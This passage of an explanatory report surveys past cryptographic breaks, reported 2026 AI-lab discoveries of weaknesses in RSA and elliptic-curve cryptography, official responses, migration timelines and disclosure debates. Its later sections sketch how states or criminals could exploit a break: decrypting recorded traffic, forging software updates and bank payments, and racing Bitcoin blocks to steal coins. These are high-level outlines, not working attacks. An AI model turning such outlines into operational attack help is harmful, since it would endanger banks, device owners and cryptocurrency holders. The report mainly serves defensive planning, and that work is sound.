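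| eMudhra | Key generation at a certification authority | 18 months | Eight certificates | Blocked certificates; no known misuse |
| SIKE | The mathematics of a new scheme | 11 years | Trials only | Removal from NIST's competition |

#### Enigma

Enigma had about 1.6 × 10^20 possible settings, or 67 bits, far too many to search by hand. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski first broke it in 1932, using stolen German documents and a procedural mistake. Operators encrypted a short setting twice at the start of every message, and Rejewski used this repetition to work out the machine's wiring.

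British codebreakers later exploited the fact that Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself. They guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, such as the opening of a weather report, and slid it along the encrypted text. They could rule out any position where a letter in the phrase lined up with the same letter in the encrypted text. For a 20-letter phrase, this eliminates slightly more than half of all positions. Machines then searched for Enigma settings that fitted the phrase at one of the remaining positions.

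To keep the codebreaking secret, the Allies had to limit how they used the decrypted messages. Before attacking a supply convoy, they often sent an aircraft for the convoy's crew to see, so that German commanders would think it had found the convoy. German investigators repeatedly concluded that the cipher was safe. Harry Hinsley, an official historian who had worked on the codebreaking, estimated that it shortened the war by at least two years. No one can test that estimate, but the codebreaking clearly had strategic value.

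#### Flame

In May 2012, researchers discovered spying software called Flame. A Microsoft licensing service that automatically signed certificates for business customers still used MD5, a hash function that Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues had broken in 2004. Flame's makers could therefore get a harmless request signed and move the signature to a harmful certificate with the same hash.

The forged certificate let an infected computer pose as Microsoft's update server to other computers on its network, which then installed Flame as though it were a Windows update. In June 2012, soon after Flame's discovery, Microsoft withdrew trust from the certificates involved.

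Marc Stevens of the Dutch research institute CWI found that the attackers behind the Flame malware had used an unpublished variant of the MD5 attack, so somebody had done original cryptanalysis in secret. *The Washington Post* attributed Flame to the United States and Israel. The attackers could have targeted an enormous number of Windows computers but infected about a thousand, presumably because wider use would have exposed them sooner.

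#### DigiNotar and eMudhra

In June 2011 an intruder broke into the poorly defended network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, and made its servers sign at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. The company noticed in July but kept quiet. In late August an Iranian user posted a warning that Google's Chrome browser had displayed because DigiNotar was not on its built-in list of authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, which disrupted the Dutch government, whose websites used its certificates.

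The eMudhra case in India shows that certificate authorities still make basic mistakes. Mint's *eMudhra intermediate CA certificates compromised* reports that eight of the company's elliptic-curve private keys, which should have been enormous random numbers, were exceptionally small, so an attacker could find them almost instantly. The Indian Express's *Why Google, Mozilla, other browsers blocked eMudhra certificates over security lapse* explains that an attacker could have used six of the keys to impersonate websites and two to sign malicious software.

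A researcher reported the keys on October 17, 2026, and Chrome and Firefox blocked them the same day. Singh's *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised* reports that public logs showed no website certificates linked to the six website keys before Chrome blocked them. The logs are an improvement since 2011, but they cover only website certificates and would not reveal a forged software signature.

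#### ROCA

RSA is only safe if its two primes are unpredictable. To save time, Infineon's chips built each prime from a fixed pattern, which made the primes much less random than they appeared. Researchers from Masaryk University found they could guess part of the pattern and calculate the rest using a method by Don Coppersmith. Breaking a 2,048-bit key took at most about 140 processor-years, which they priced at $20,000 to $40,000. Breaking an ordinary key of that length would cost roughly a trillion times as much at the prices of 2026's factoring records.

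The researchers told Infineon in February 2017, and Estonia's government learned of the flaw at the end of August. Estonians use their identity cards to sign contracts and vote online. In November the government suspended the affected certificates and let people replace their RSA keys with elliptic-curve keys, often over the internet.

#### SIKE

Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE in July 2022, a few weeks after NIST had advanced it to a fourth round. The main ingredient of their attack was a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, so it had been available since SIKE's underlying method was introduced in 2011. AI models with a wide knowledge of mathematics may be good at finding such overlooked connections.

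In 2019, while SIKE was still in the competition, Google and Cloudflare tested it on some live browser connections. They combined it with an elliptic curve, so the 2022 attack did not expose the data.

### Why these cases may understate a universal break

Apart from Enigma, each failure affected one chip maker, one company, an outdated hash function or a scheme still being evaluated. Defenders had a sound replacement available. Estonia could switch to elliptic curves, and browser users could rely on other certification authorities. A sudden practical break of both RSA and elliptic curves would affect most of the world's older systems at once, and many of them have no alternative installed.

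The repairs relied on working cryptography. Browser makers sent out lists of blocked certificates, and computers accepted the lists because they could use digital signatures to verify where they came from. If an attacker could forge those signatures, a computer could not tell a genuine repair from a malicious one. People would have to deliver some fixes by hand, or use a hash-based signature system that they had installed in advance.

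A mathematical break would also be easier to use widely than PHP2Shell. Attackers had to adapt PHP2Shell to each build of the software, and even then most attempts failed. A method that recovers elliptic-curve keys would not need to be adapted in this way, though cost could still limit its use. If each key cost tens of thousands of dollars to recover, as with ROCA, attackers would target banks and governments before ordinary people's phones.

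The known cases are also a biased sample, because somebody had to notice them. DigiNotar's intruder might have gone undetected for longer without one browser's built-in list. Enigma is the best-documented case of a break used only to read messages, and public accounts of it began to appear only in the 1970s.

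## Official warnings, expert forecasts and the time needed to replace cryptography

The most important recent discoveries may also be missing from the public record. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet and told the US government, but they did not publish the details. Outsiders cannot test these findings as they could test the attack on HAWK, so they can judge them only by what informed people say and how those people's organizations act.

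### Two weeks of rumors and statements

On November 24, Scott Aaronson wrote in a comment on his blog that he had heard many rumors of a polynomial-time factoring method that one or both labs were supposedly keeping secret. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, Aaronson did not know how much to believe this but was "virtually certain" that the labs were holding back at least one major cryptography result. Four days later, an app developer posted a rumor that an AI lab had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people.

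Online observers soon found more supposed clues. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that on November 29 an Anthropic engineer drew attention to CIRG, the panel that assessed the lattice attack. Hours later, an MIT workshop organizer renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Germany's cybersecurity agency examined the claim about RSA. On November 30 Anthropic published its lattice papers, which probably explain both clues and do not concern RSA.

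The rumor looked baseless for two days, until the NSA, the main US codebreaking agency, issued a joint statement with two other US cybersecurity offices on December 2. They said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. In a separate release that day, the NSA said the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat", as WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports.

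The two phrases are compatible, and the officials' wording leaves two possibilities open. The threat could be immediate but not widespread, if only a rich government could afford an attack, and only against a few keys. Or an attack could need another year of work, in which case the threat would not be immediate even if it eventually affected everyone.

Britain's government agreed on December 3 that the threat was significant but not immediate or widespread, according to CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*. The same day, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that there was a valid discovery but gave no specifics.

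Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in anyone's software. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

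A day later, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

### What outsiders can infer

None of the official statements names the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, came closest after his company received a briefing. techAU's *Current cryptography has a flaw* quotes his advice to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" is affected. Outsiders do not know how many steps an attack would take, whether it would need a quantum computer, whether the companies found the same weakness, or whether anybody else has found it.

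The official statements would fit either a method that reduced 2,048-bit RSA from 112 bits of security to 100, which nobody could run, or an attack that a government could carry out next year. VandeHei's account suggests something closer to the second, but it does not identify who made that assessment.

Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's technical guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum schemes. With the best published factoring method, going from 2,048 to 3,072 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about 65,000. If the work grew only with the cube of the key length, the longer key would multiply it by about 3.4 and add almost no protection. So the advice makes more sense if the NSA believes that longer RSA keys still help. But the agency did not say in the guidance that anyone had weakened RSA, and it may simply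 have given its usual advice.

Claims to have broken RSA have a poor record. In 2021 the respected cryptographer Claus Schnorr circulated a paper on factoring whose abstract ended, "This destroys the RSA cryptosystem." Wayner (2021) points out in *What's next for encryption if the RSA algorithm is broken?* that anyone with such a method can prove it by factoring a public challenge number. Nobody managed to do this with Schnorr's method.

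OpenAI and Anthropic have not given a public demonstration either, but their claim is more credible than the November rumors because two competing companies made it together and two governments accept it. Both companies are also moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had planned. AI companies have an obvious interest in making their models sound powerful, but they would be unlikely to rush an expensive migration just for publicity. This is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, but much weaker evidence of how serious they are.

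### Forecasts of a break

In October 2026, before the warnings, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin said, without giving a probability, that AI mathematics could plausibly break encryption within two years. AI's success with famous mathematical problems makes it reasonable to take the possibility seriously.

Some of the experts cited by The Straits Times reply that these successes may not help anyone break RSA, because an attacker still needs a fast way to find the two primes. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that cryptographers who reviewed the lattice attack also expect a long path to practical use. Their doubts are well founded for lattices, where they could read the papers, but are weak evidence about the undisclosed findings. After the US announcement, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek wrote that the cryptographers he talks to believe the timelines have "abruptly changed".

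Forecasts about quantum computers rest on more public evidence. In spring 2026, Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break Bitcoin's 256-bit elliptic curve, about one-twentieth of an earlier estimate. The start-up Oratomic estimated that as few as 10,000 neutral-atom qubits could be enough. Justin Drake, who co-wrote Google's paper, gives at least a 10 percent chance that a quantum computer will recover a Bitcoin private key by 2032, according to Protos' *Cloudflare's 2029 quantum sprint raises Bitcoin alarm bells*. Cloudflare reports that a senior IBM security executive could not rule out quantum attacks on high-value targets as early as 2029.

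British officials have kept their timetable, which allows until 2035 for full migration. After the lattice papers appeared, Whitehouse told organizations to keep to the existing dates, ITPro reports. On December 3 he said they must meet those dates because of the new discovery. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the warning strengthened the case for organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to migrate faster.

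Cloudflare, by contrast, moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027, citing "new information". Prince and Whitehouse may still agree about the danger, because Cloudflare can upgrade its own network quickly, whereas the NCSC has to set dates that hospitals and power companies can meet. Those dates could be too late, however. The schedules that companies like Cloudflare set for themselves are probably better evidence of how worried informed people are.

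### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed a simple way to decide whether a migration is already late. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until somebody can break it. The data are at risk if

x + y > z.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a hospital has records that must stay secret for 20 years and needs four years to replace its encryption. Suppose also that a quantum computer breaks the old encryption seven years later, at the end of 2033. Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that IBM aims to build a 100,000-qubit machine by 2033. The most compact designs for breaking RSA-2048 need about that many qubits.

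Here x + y is 24, far more than 7. An eavesdropper who stores a record today can read it in 2033, 13 years too early. A record sent just before the hospital switches in 2030 should stay secret until 2050, so the eavesdropper can read it 17 years too early. Payment details that matter for only one year are safe, because 1 + 4 is less than 7.

If an AI system discovers a fast attack that runs on ordinary computers in six months, z is 0.5 and the payment details are no longer safe either. For three and a half years, an attacker could read whatever the hospital sent using the old encryption. If the hospital's signatures relied on the same mathematics, the attacker could forge those too. Signatures mostly need to be safe only until the hospital replaces them, so x is close to zero and the comparison is between y and z.

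The main difficulty is that nobody knows z. A quantum attack requires a large machine, so people may have some notice. Even so, Cloudflare warned in October 2025 that, by conservative estimates, less than three years would pass between the first quantum computer that beats ordinary computers at factoring and one that breaks RSA-2048. An attack discovered by AI might run on existing computers, so it could come with much less notice.

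It is therefore better to treat z as a range of possibilities. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a break each year. The chance of one during a four-year migration is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 percent. Finishing in one year reduces this to 5 percent. For a record that must stay secret for 20 years and is sent just before the switch, the chance of a break while it is still sensitive falls only from 71 to 66 percent, because the record stays sensitive long after the migration ends. A faster migration still helps, since the hospital sends three fewer years of records under the old encryption.

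### Deadlines and progress

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set deadlines for US government systems. Matishak and Martin report a final date of 2035, with earlier dates for the most important systems. The Free Press Journal instead reports that the order moved the final date from 2035 to 2030. The table follows Matishak and Martin, who separate key agreement from signatures.

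| Who | What they must or plan to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | Require quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases | January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Migrate their own systems | Mid-2027 |
| Cloudflare | Complete its migration | 2027 |
| British organizations | Find vulnerable systems and make a plan | 2028 |
| Google | Complete its migration | 2029 |
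| US government, most important systems | Replace key agreement | 2030 |
| US government, most important systems | Replace signatures | 2031 |
| British organizations | Complete the highest-priority work | 2031 |
| US agencies and British organizations | Migrate everything else | 2035 |

The web is adopting post-quantum encryption well ahead of these dates. The share of human traffic to Cloudflare that uses it passed half in October 2025, was above 65 percent in April 2026, and reached 73 percent by December. Whitehouse put the protected share of internet traffic in Britain at about 70 percent.

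But a visit to a website often involves two connections. The browser connects to a company such as Cloudflare, which then fetches data from the website's own computer, called the origin server. According to Tom's Hardware, only 18 percent of origin servers support post-quantum methods. An eavesdropper who cannot read the first connection might therefore record the same password or medical form on the second.

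Adoption is also uneven between industries. Tom's Hardware names aviation, healthcare and industrial control as slow to change. No company or government can order Bitcoin users to upgrade. The network's last two major upgrades took two and four years, and Chaincode Labs, a Bitcoin development group, estimates that a full post-quantum migration could take seven. A seven-year migration that began now would finish in 2033, after the date in Drake's forecast.

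### Why signatures and hardware take longer

A browser and a server can start using a new key-agreement method as soon as both support it. A new signature method requires more cooperation, because certification authorities have to issue new certificates, servers have to send them, and browsers have to accept them. Old devices may not support them.

The size of post-quantum certificates is another obstacle. Tom's Hardware puts the data exchanged in a connection with ordinary post-quantum certificates at about 15 kilobytes, enough to cause a noticeable delay. Cloudflare plans to use Merkle Tree Certificates instead. A certification authority hashes a large batch of certificates in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash remains, which it signs. To show that its certificate belongs to the batch, a website sends one neighboring hash from each level, and the browser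 uses them to recompute the final hash. A batch of about a million certificates has 20 levels, so the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, compared with 2,420 bytes for a single ML-DSA-44 signature. The saving is greatest when the browser has already received and checked the signed final hash.

Adding the new signatures is also not enough, because an attacker who can forge RSA signatures can use them against any computer that still accepts them. The owner has to turn the old method off, which cuts off any device that has not upgraded. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026) identifies long-lived keys, including those that sign software and certificates, as the greatest danger, since one forgery can give lasting access. Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare expects the first quantum attackers to choose such targets because their machines will be scarce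 and expensive.

Hardware can be even harder to fix. Many devices store a public key in a chip and run only firmware (the basic software that starts the device) signed with the matching private key. Manufacturers make the stored key permanent so that malicious software can't replace it. If it is an RSA key, an ordinary update can't switch the chip to post-quantum signatures. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports the NSA's warning that such equipment may need costly replacement.

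This makes the purchase date especially important. A controller bought in 2026 with an unchangeable RSA key might remain in a power plant for 20 years. Unless the owner replaces it early, its remaining service life counts toward the migration time in Mosca's inequality. The NSA advises owners to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Isolation limits who can send the controller a forged update, but it does little against one that a technician carries in on a laptop.

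### Preparing to replace the replacement

Moving from RSA to ML-KEM helps against AI-discovered attacks on RSA, but it would not help if AI later found a practical attack on ML-KEM. OpenAI and Anthropic say the weaknesses they have not disclosed do not affect the new standards. This is a strong reason to migrate now, but later models could still find weaknesses in those standards.

An organization should therefore expect to migrate more than once. Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm quickly without rebuilding the system. In Mosca's terms, it reduces y, the migration time, for the next change. A bank might spend four years finding every use of RSA and rewriting programs that assume a signature is 256 bytes long. If it also records where each algorithm is used and lets administrators change algorithms through a central setting, the next migration might take months.

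Cryptographic agility depends on hardware as well as software. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants equipment to have enough spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. A card designed around short elliptic-curve signatures may have no room for SLH-DSA's much longer ones. The update mechanism must also remain secure after current cryptography is broken, which is a good reason to install a hash-based signature key in important devices now.

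Each extra algorithm a system supports adds code that may contain mistakes, and an attacker may be able to trick two computers into using the weakest one they both support. A system designed to switch algorithms therefore needs a reliable way to remove old ones as well as add new ones.

### Whom to tell, and when

Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the software's maintainers, give them time to prepare a patch, and then publish. This works less well for a mathematical weakness in a system like RSA, because no single company is responsible for RSA and replacing it takes years. The PHP maintainers could not keep their flaws secret for the full ten weeks they had planned. Knowledge of a weakness in RSA would be much more valuable, and it is unlikely to stay secret until every government and hospital has migrated, so the public will probably have to hear about the weakness long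 before the migration is complete.

The US government is considering tighter control of AI research on cryptography. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to stop this research and confine future work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. A later article, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), relays Reuters' account that Anthropic had held back this work since October, that Google stopped in November, and that OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. Reuters also reported that the NSA is considering security clearances for researchers, limits on what commercial users can do, and a right to see important findings first.

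There is a good case for some secrecy. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Publishing a method before most systems have migrated would let any attacker use it without having to discover or steal it. Even announcing that a weakness exists would show rivals that it is worth looking for.

But a pause also stops researchers from finding weaknesses for defenders to fix. OpenAI and Anthropic made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others with similar models could make them too. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Clearances would exclude many foreign cryptographers, even though there are already too few experts to check AI's results. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so a first look would let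 it exploit a weakness before others could repair it.

Silence does harm even when the secret is kept, because organizations cannot tell which systems to fix first and rumors take the place of information. Ciaran Martin, formerly of the NCSC, blamed the AI companies' silence for turning the November episode into "a clown show". Alarm is also harmful. The warnings unsettled cryptocurrency markets, and an organization that rushes may install badly tested code or break a service that people depend on.

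In spring 2026, Google withheld its quantum algorithm for attacking elliptic curves but published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that let outsiders check that Google had an attack without learning how to perform it. The December statement from OpenAI and Anthropic offered no such proof, but the companies could still adopt a similar compromise. They could name the affected algorithms and key sizes, give a rough cost for an attack, and let a small international group of cryptographers check the details. This would give attackers some help deciding where to look, but Prince has already told them to look at RSA and elliptic curves. Defenders would gain more, because they could judge whether a 2,048-bit key needs replacing this month or can wait until 2030.

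## How states and criminals could use a cryptographic break

The harm from a cryptographic break depends on who has it and which kind of algorithm it defeats. To use it, intelligence services and criminal gangs also need other resources, such as access to a network or a way to spend stolen money.

### Reading recorded traffic in secret

Suppose an intelligence service discovers how to break elliptic-curve key agreement using ordinary computers. It first needs recordings of encrypted traffic, which it can get by tapping cables or making a telephone company copy the traffic. The recordings show which computers connected to each other and when, so analysts can pick out a foreign ministry's connections. For each connection, they recover the session key and decrypt the data, including any passwords.

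Every TLS 1.3 connection uses new secret numbers, so an attacker has to solve a new problem each time. If each key cost $10,000 to recover, $1 billion a year would decrypt 100,000 connections, enough to spy on a few governments but not to watch a whole population. At one cent a key, the same budget would decrypt 100 billion connections. Post-quantum encryption would still protect much new browser traffic, but not traffic recorded before it was adopted.

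Attackers can collect some encrypted data without a wiretap. Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can encrypt the amount of a payment and any attached note, but it stores the encrypted data on a ledger that anyone can copy. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that someone who could break elliptic curve cryptography and knew a user's address could decrypt that user's old payments. Upgrading Zcash later would not make those payments private again.

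Decryption leaves no trace on the victim's computers, so a secret break would probably be discovered through a leak or careless use. A cautious government would act on only some of what it read, as the Allies did with Enigma. It might be less cautious at home, where police could use decrypted messages to find a journalist's sources and then say the information came from an informer.

### Military communications

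Codebreaking has helped widen a war before. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram offering Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the First World War. British codebreakers read it and passed it to Washington. American newspapers printed it on March 1, and Congress declared war on April 6. German submarine attacks on American ships were also a cause.

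Reading an enemy's messages can also calm a crisis if the messages show that the enemy is not preparing to attack. So it is hard to say whether a secret break would make war more likely overall.

A path to nuclear war is much more speculative. A forger who had broken RSA could not simply send a launch order, because American crews check orders against sealed codes they already hold, and the forger would also have to transmit the order over military channels. A more plausible danger is that a government learns that a rival has been reading its messages, fears that the rival can now find its missile submarines, and puts its forces on higher alert. This is a guess about how frightened governments behave, and no clear historical case supports it.

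### Forged software updates

A group that can forge signatures could try to send a destructive update to millions of devices. It would have to do the following:

1. Read the manufacturer's public key from any device that contains it, and compute the private key.
2. Write an update that erases disks or locks users out, and sign it.
3. Get the update to the devices, by taking over the manufacturer's download server or by redirecting the devices to a false one.
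4. Reach enough devices before somebody notices and blocks the update.

The third step is probably the hardest for criminals. A state that controls an internet provider can redirect traffic inside its borders but has less reach elsewhere. But a general break in elliptic curves would help with this step too. According to Babbush and colleagues, these curves also protect web connections, administrators' remote logins to cloud servers, and some of the records that tell computers where to find a website.

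An accident in July 2024 gives some idea of the possible scale of an attack. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, and owners could repair most machines by deleting one file, but an attacker would make the damage much harder to undo.

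Many companies release updates to a small share of customers first, but an attacker who can forge update signatures could ignore that schedule. Offline backups would save the data, but reconnecting a restored computer would be unsafe until its owner installed a new way of checking updates, because it would still accept the forged signatures. Equipment on a separate network would be harder to reach. The attacker would also need different malicious code for each type of device, so one signature break would not automatically disable everything that relied on it.

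### Forged and delayed payments

To steal from a bank by forging a payment instruction, a group needs access to the network that carries such instructions and knowledge of how the bank writes them. It also needs accounts where it can receive the money and quickly move it out.

The 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank shows why getting the money out matters. Thieves broke into the bank's computers and used its credentials to send 35 instructions, worth almost $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The instructions looked authentic, but the New York bank held most of them back for other reasons. Of the $101 million that went out, $20 million came back after a bank questioned a misspelled name. Most of the other $81 million disappeared through casinos in the Philippines. If the thieves had been able to forge signatures, they could have skipped part of the break-in, but they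 would still have had to get the money out.

Card companies can often reverse a customer's payment, but transfers through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks, are final once they settle. A victim then depends on the receiving bank to freeze the funds.

If banks could no longer tell real instructions from forged ones, they might stop sending payments. Eurasia Review's *What If The World’s Money Stopped Moving?* argues that this delay could at first cost more than theft. In October 2026, Fedwire handled an average of 927,264 transfers a day worth $4.94 trillion, or about $5.3 million each. A bank that can receive payments but not send them builds up money that other banks were counting on. Those banks may then delay their own payments to avoid running short.

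The Federal Reserve has a procedure for offline transfers, in which one authorized person starts a payment and another verifies it, but it says in its guidance that the procedure can't handle a widespread outage. In Britain, about half the payments in the main large-value system come from institutions that use another bank's connection, so a healthy institution could lose access because that bank had a problem.

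The financial system can survive short payment outages. On February 27, 2025, according to Eurasia Review, an ordinary technical failure shut down the European Central Bank's main payment system for about ten hours and its securities settlement system for about eight. This delayed payments and trades but did not start a financial crisis. An outage caused by a cryptographic failure could last longer, because engineers would have to replace the method of authorizing payments as well as restart the computers.

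### Estimates of the economic loss

The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a far more alarming estimate in 2023. Herman and Butler, in *Prosperity at Risk*, modeled an adversary that uses a quantum computer to get into Fedwire and stop banks from settling payments. The model first estimates the direct losses to the bank under attack, then follows the effects through the financial system and the wider economy. The results cover the attack and a six-month recession after it:

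| Scenario | Fall in annual real GDP | Indirect loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | More than 10 percent | $2 trillion |
| Maximum impact | 17 percent | $3.3 trillion |

For comparison, US output fell by about 4 percent from peak to trough in the recession of 2007–09. Herman and Butler's estimate is of "GDP-at-risk", which means roughly how far output could fall in a bad outcome, not how far it would fall on average.

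The model assumes that a quantum computer would give the adversary access to Fedwire and that the adversary could then halt settlement. Recovering a key would not necessarily do either, since a payment network has other controls. The calculations also use data from mid-2022, when Fedwire's users had different balance sheets and almost nobody had post-quantum encryption. Herman and Butler acknowledge that they relied on several assumptions and extrapolated data, but think they probably underestimated the damage. Past supporters of Hudson's quantum program include companies that sell quantum-security products, which is another reason for some caution.

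The estimate is most useful for judging what a long failure of the payment system might cost, whatever the cause. It provides little evidence about how likely a cryptographic break is to cause such a failure.

Welburn and Strong of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, produced a much smaller estimate. They used an input–output model, which traces how a stoppage in one business reduces sales and supplies in others. Hudson Institute's *Getting the Big Banks to Confront the Quantum Challenge* reports their finding that a cyberattack that stopped JPMorgan Chase's operations for one day would cost the US economy more than $3.5 billion. Hudson's baseline loss is about 570 times as large. Most of that gap presumably comes from the financial panic and recession in Hudson's scenario, so the loss would depend largely on whether the authorities could contain a stoppage before it became a panic.

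Official warnings have since become more urgent. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate markets in more than 130 jurisdictions, published a report on November 19, 2026. According to Seers and Lang's Reuters article, *Global securities watchdog urges immediate action on quantum risks to finance*, the report warned that a quantum computer could undermine secure communications and other critical market functions within five years. IOSCO told firms to draw up migration plans and press their suppliers, and said the industry's preparations were still at an early stage. It also warned regulators about "quantum washing", in which companies exaggerate what their quantum technology can do. The article gives no estimate of losses.

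None of these studies models a break found by AI. The Bank of England lists frontier AI alongside quantum computing as a cryptographic risk, according to PYMNTS's *AI Math Breakthroughs Put Bank Encryption on Notice*. An attack found by AI might run on ordinary computers and come without warning, so Hudson's figures don't directly apply to it.

### Stolen cryptocurrency

With a cryptographic break, cryptocurrency is easier to steal than bank deposits. The thief reads a public key from the ledger, computes the private key, and signs a payment to an address they control. They don't need to break into a bank's network, and usually nobody can reverse the payment.

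Many Bitcoin addresses give some protection because the ledger stores only a hash of the public key until the owner first spends from the address. That first spend reveals the full key, which exposes any coins left there or received later. Other types of address show the public key from the start.

Glassnode's *Measuring Bitcoin's Quantum-Exposed Supply* counts 6.04 million bitcoins with visible public keys, or 30.2 percent of all bitcoins issued. Of these, 1.92 million are at addresses that reveal the key by design. The other 4.12 million are exposed by how their owners manage them, mostly through address reuse. Babbush and colleagues put the total at about 6.9 million.

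Owners could remove much of the exposure without waiting for new cryptography. Exchanges, which hold coins for customers, account for more than 1.6 million of the exposed bitcoins. Glassnode found visible keys for 5 percent of the coins it attributes to Coinbase but 85 percent of those it attributes to Binance. It found none for the coins held by the US, British and Salvadoran governments.

Making a payment reveals the owner's public key, even if it was previously hidden. The payment then waits for the network to record it in a block, which takes ten minutes on average for Bitcoin. A thief who computed the private key during that wait could send a competing payment with a higher fee. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a fast quantum computer that had done half the calculation in advance would need about nine minutes.

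Blocks arrive at random, so if the average wait is T minutes, the chance that none arrives within t minutes is e^(−t/T). For Bitcoin, this chance is e^(−9/10), or about 41 percent. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a one-minute attack, which a better algorithm or more hardware might make possible.

| Cryptocurrency | Average wait for a block | Thief's chance with a nine-minute attack | Thief's chance with a one-minute attack |
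|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 10 minutes | 41% | 90% |
| Litecoin | 2.5 minutes | 3% | 67% |
| Zcash | 75 seconds | 0.07% | 45% |
| Dogecoin | 1 minute | 0.01% | 37% |

These figures assume that the real payment would go into the next block. If the network were busy, the thief would have longer. The owner could offer a higher fee to get the payment recorded first, but the thief would pay the fee out of the stolen money and could offer nearly all of it.

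Theft would be hard to hide, because the ledger is public. A thief who emptied several large exchanges would crash the price of the stolen coins, and exchanges could refuse coins traced to the theft. A thief would do better to start with old coins whose owners have probably died or lost their keys, and to sell them slowly. Babbush and colleagues count about 2.3 million exposed bitcoins at addresses that have not made a payment in five years. They suggest that the world might first learn of a working quantum codebreaker from such thefts.

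About 1.7 million bitcoins are held at the oldest type of address, mostly 50 to an address. One machine that could break a key every nine minutes would need roughly seven months to take them all.

Nobody can move coins whose private keys are lost, so upgrading Bitcoin would not protect them. Bitcoin users are debating whether to do nothing, make the old coins unspendable after a deadline, or limit how many can move in each block. An informal poll at a 2025 conference found about equal support for each option. A deadline would keep the coins from thieves, but any owner who missed it would lose their savings.

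Stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, concentrate more control in fewer keys. On Ethereum, a handful of administrator accounts control the two largest, Tether and USD Coin, and the public keys of those accounts are visible. Babbush and colleagues explain that someone who derived enough of the private keys could create unbacked tokens or rewrite the program that governs the currency. A quick halt in trading might contain some of the damage. The Block reports that the Ethereum Foundation has brought forward to mid-2028 its target for making the network's base layer resistant to quantum and AI attacks. The tokens and programs built on top would still need their own upgrades.

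### A break that everyone learns about at once

Suppose somebody posts a program that recovers a 2,048-bit RSA private key in an hour on a rented server. Criminals who could never have found the method themselves could run it the same day. Banks, browser makers and software companies would then have to choose between accepting RSA signatures that might be forged and cutting off every customer and device that still depends on them.

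Much of the early harm could therefore come from defenders shutting down systems, as police forces and government agencies did during the PHP emergency. A hospital might disconnect from its suppliers, and a bank might hold payments it could no longer verify. The longer the shutdown lasted, the more pressure both organizations would feel to reconnect with weak protection.

Many systems would still work. AES and hash functions do not depend on factoring. When a bank must approve a chip-card purchase, it verifies the card with a symmetric key that both hold, so many shop payments could continue if shops could still connect to banks. An old contract would remain credible if both parties had kept copies. A break limited to RSA would not affect elliptic-curve signatures.

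Confusion about which algorithms were affected could do harm even without an attack. During the November rumors, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft of Anthropic's lattice papers, told the public that they did not threaten Bitcoin or Ethereum. The Block quotes him asking afterward why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to outsiders to reassure people.

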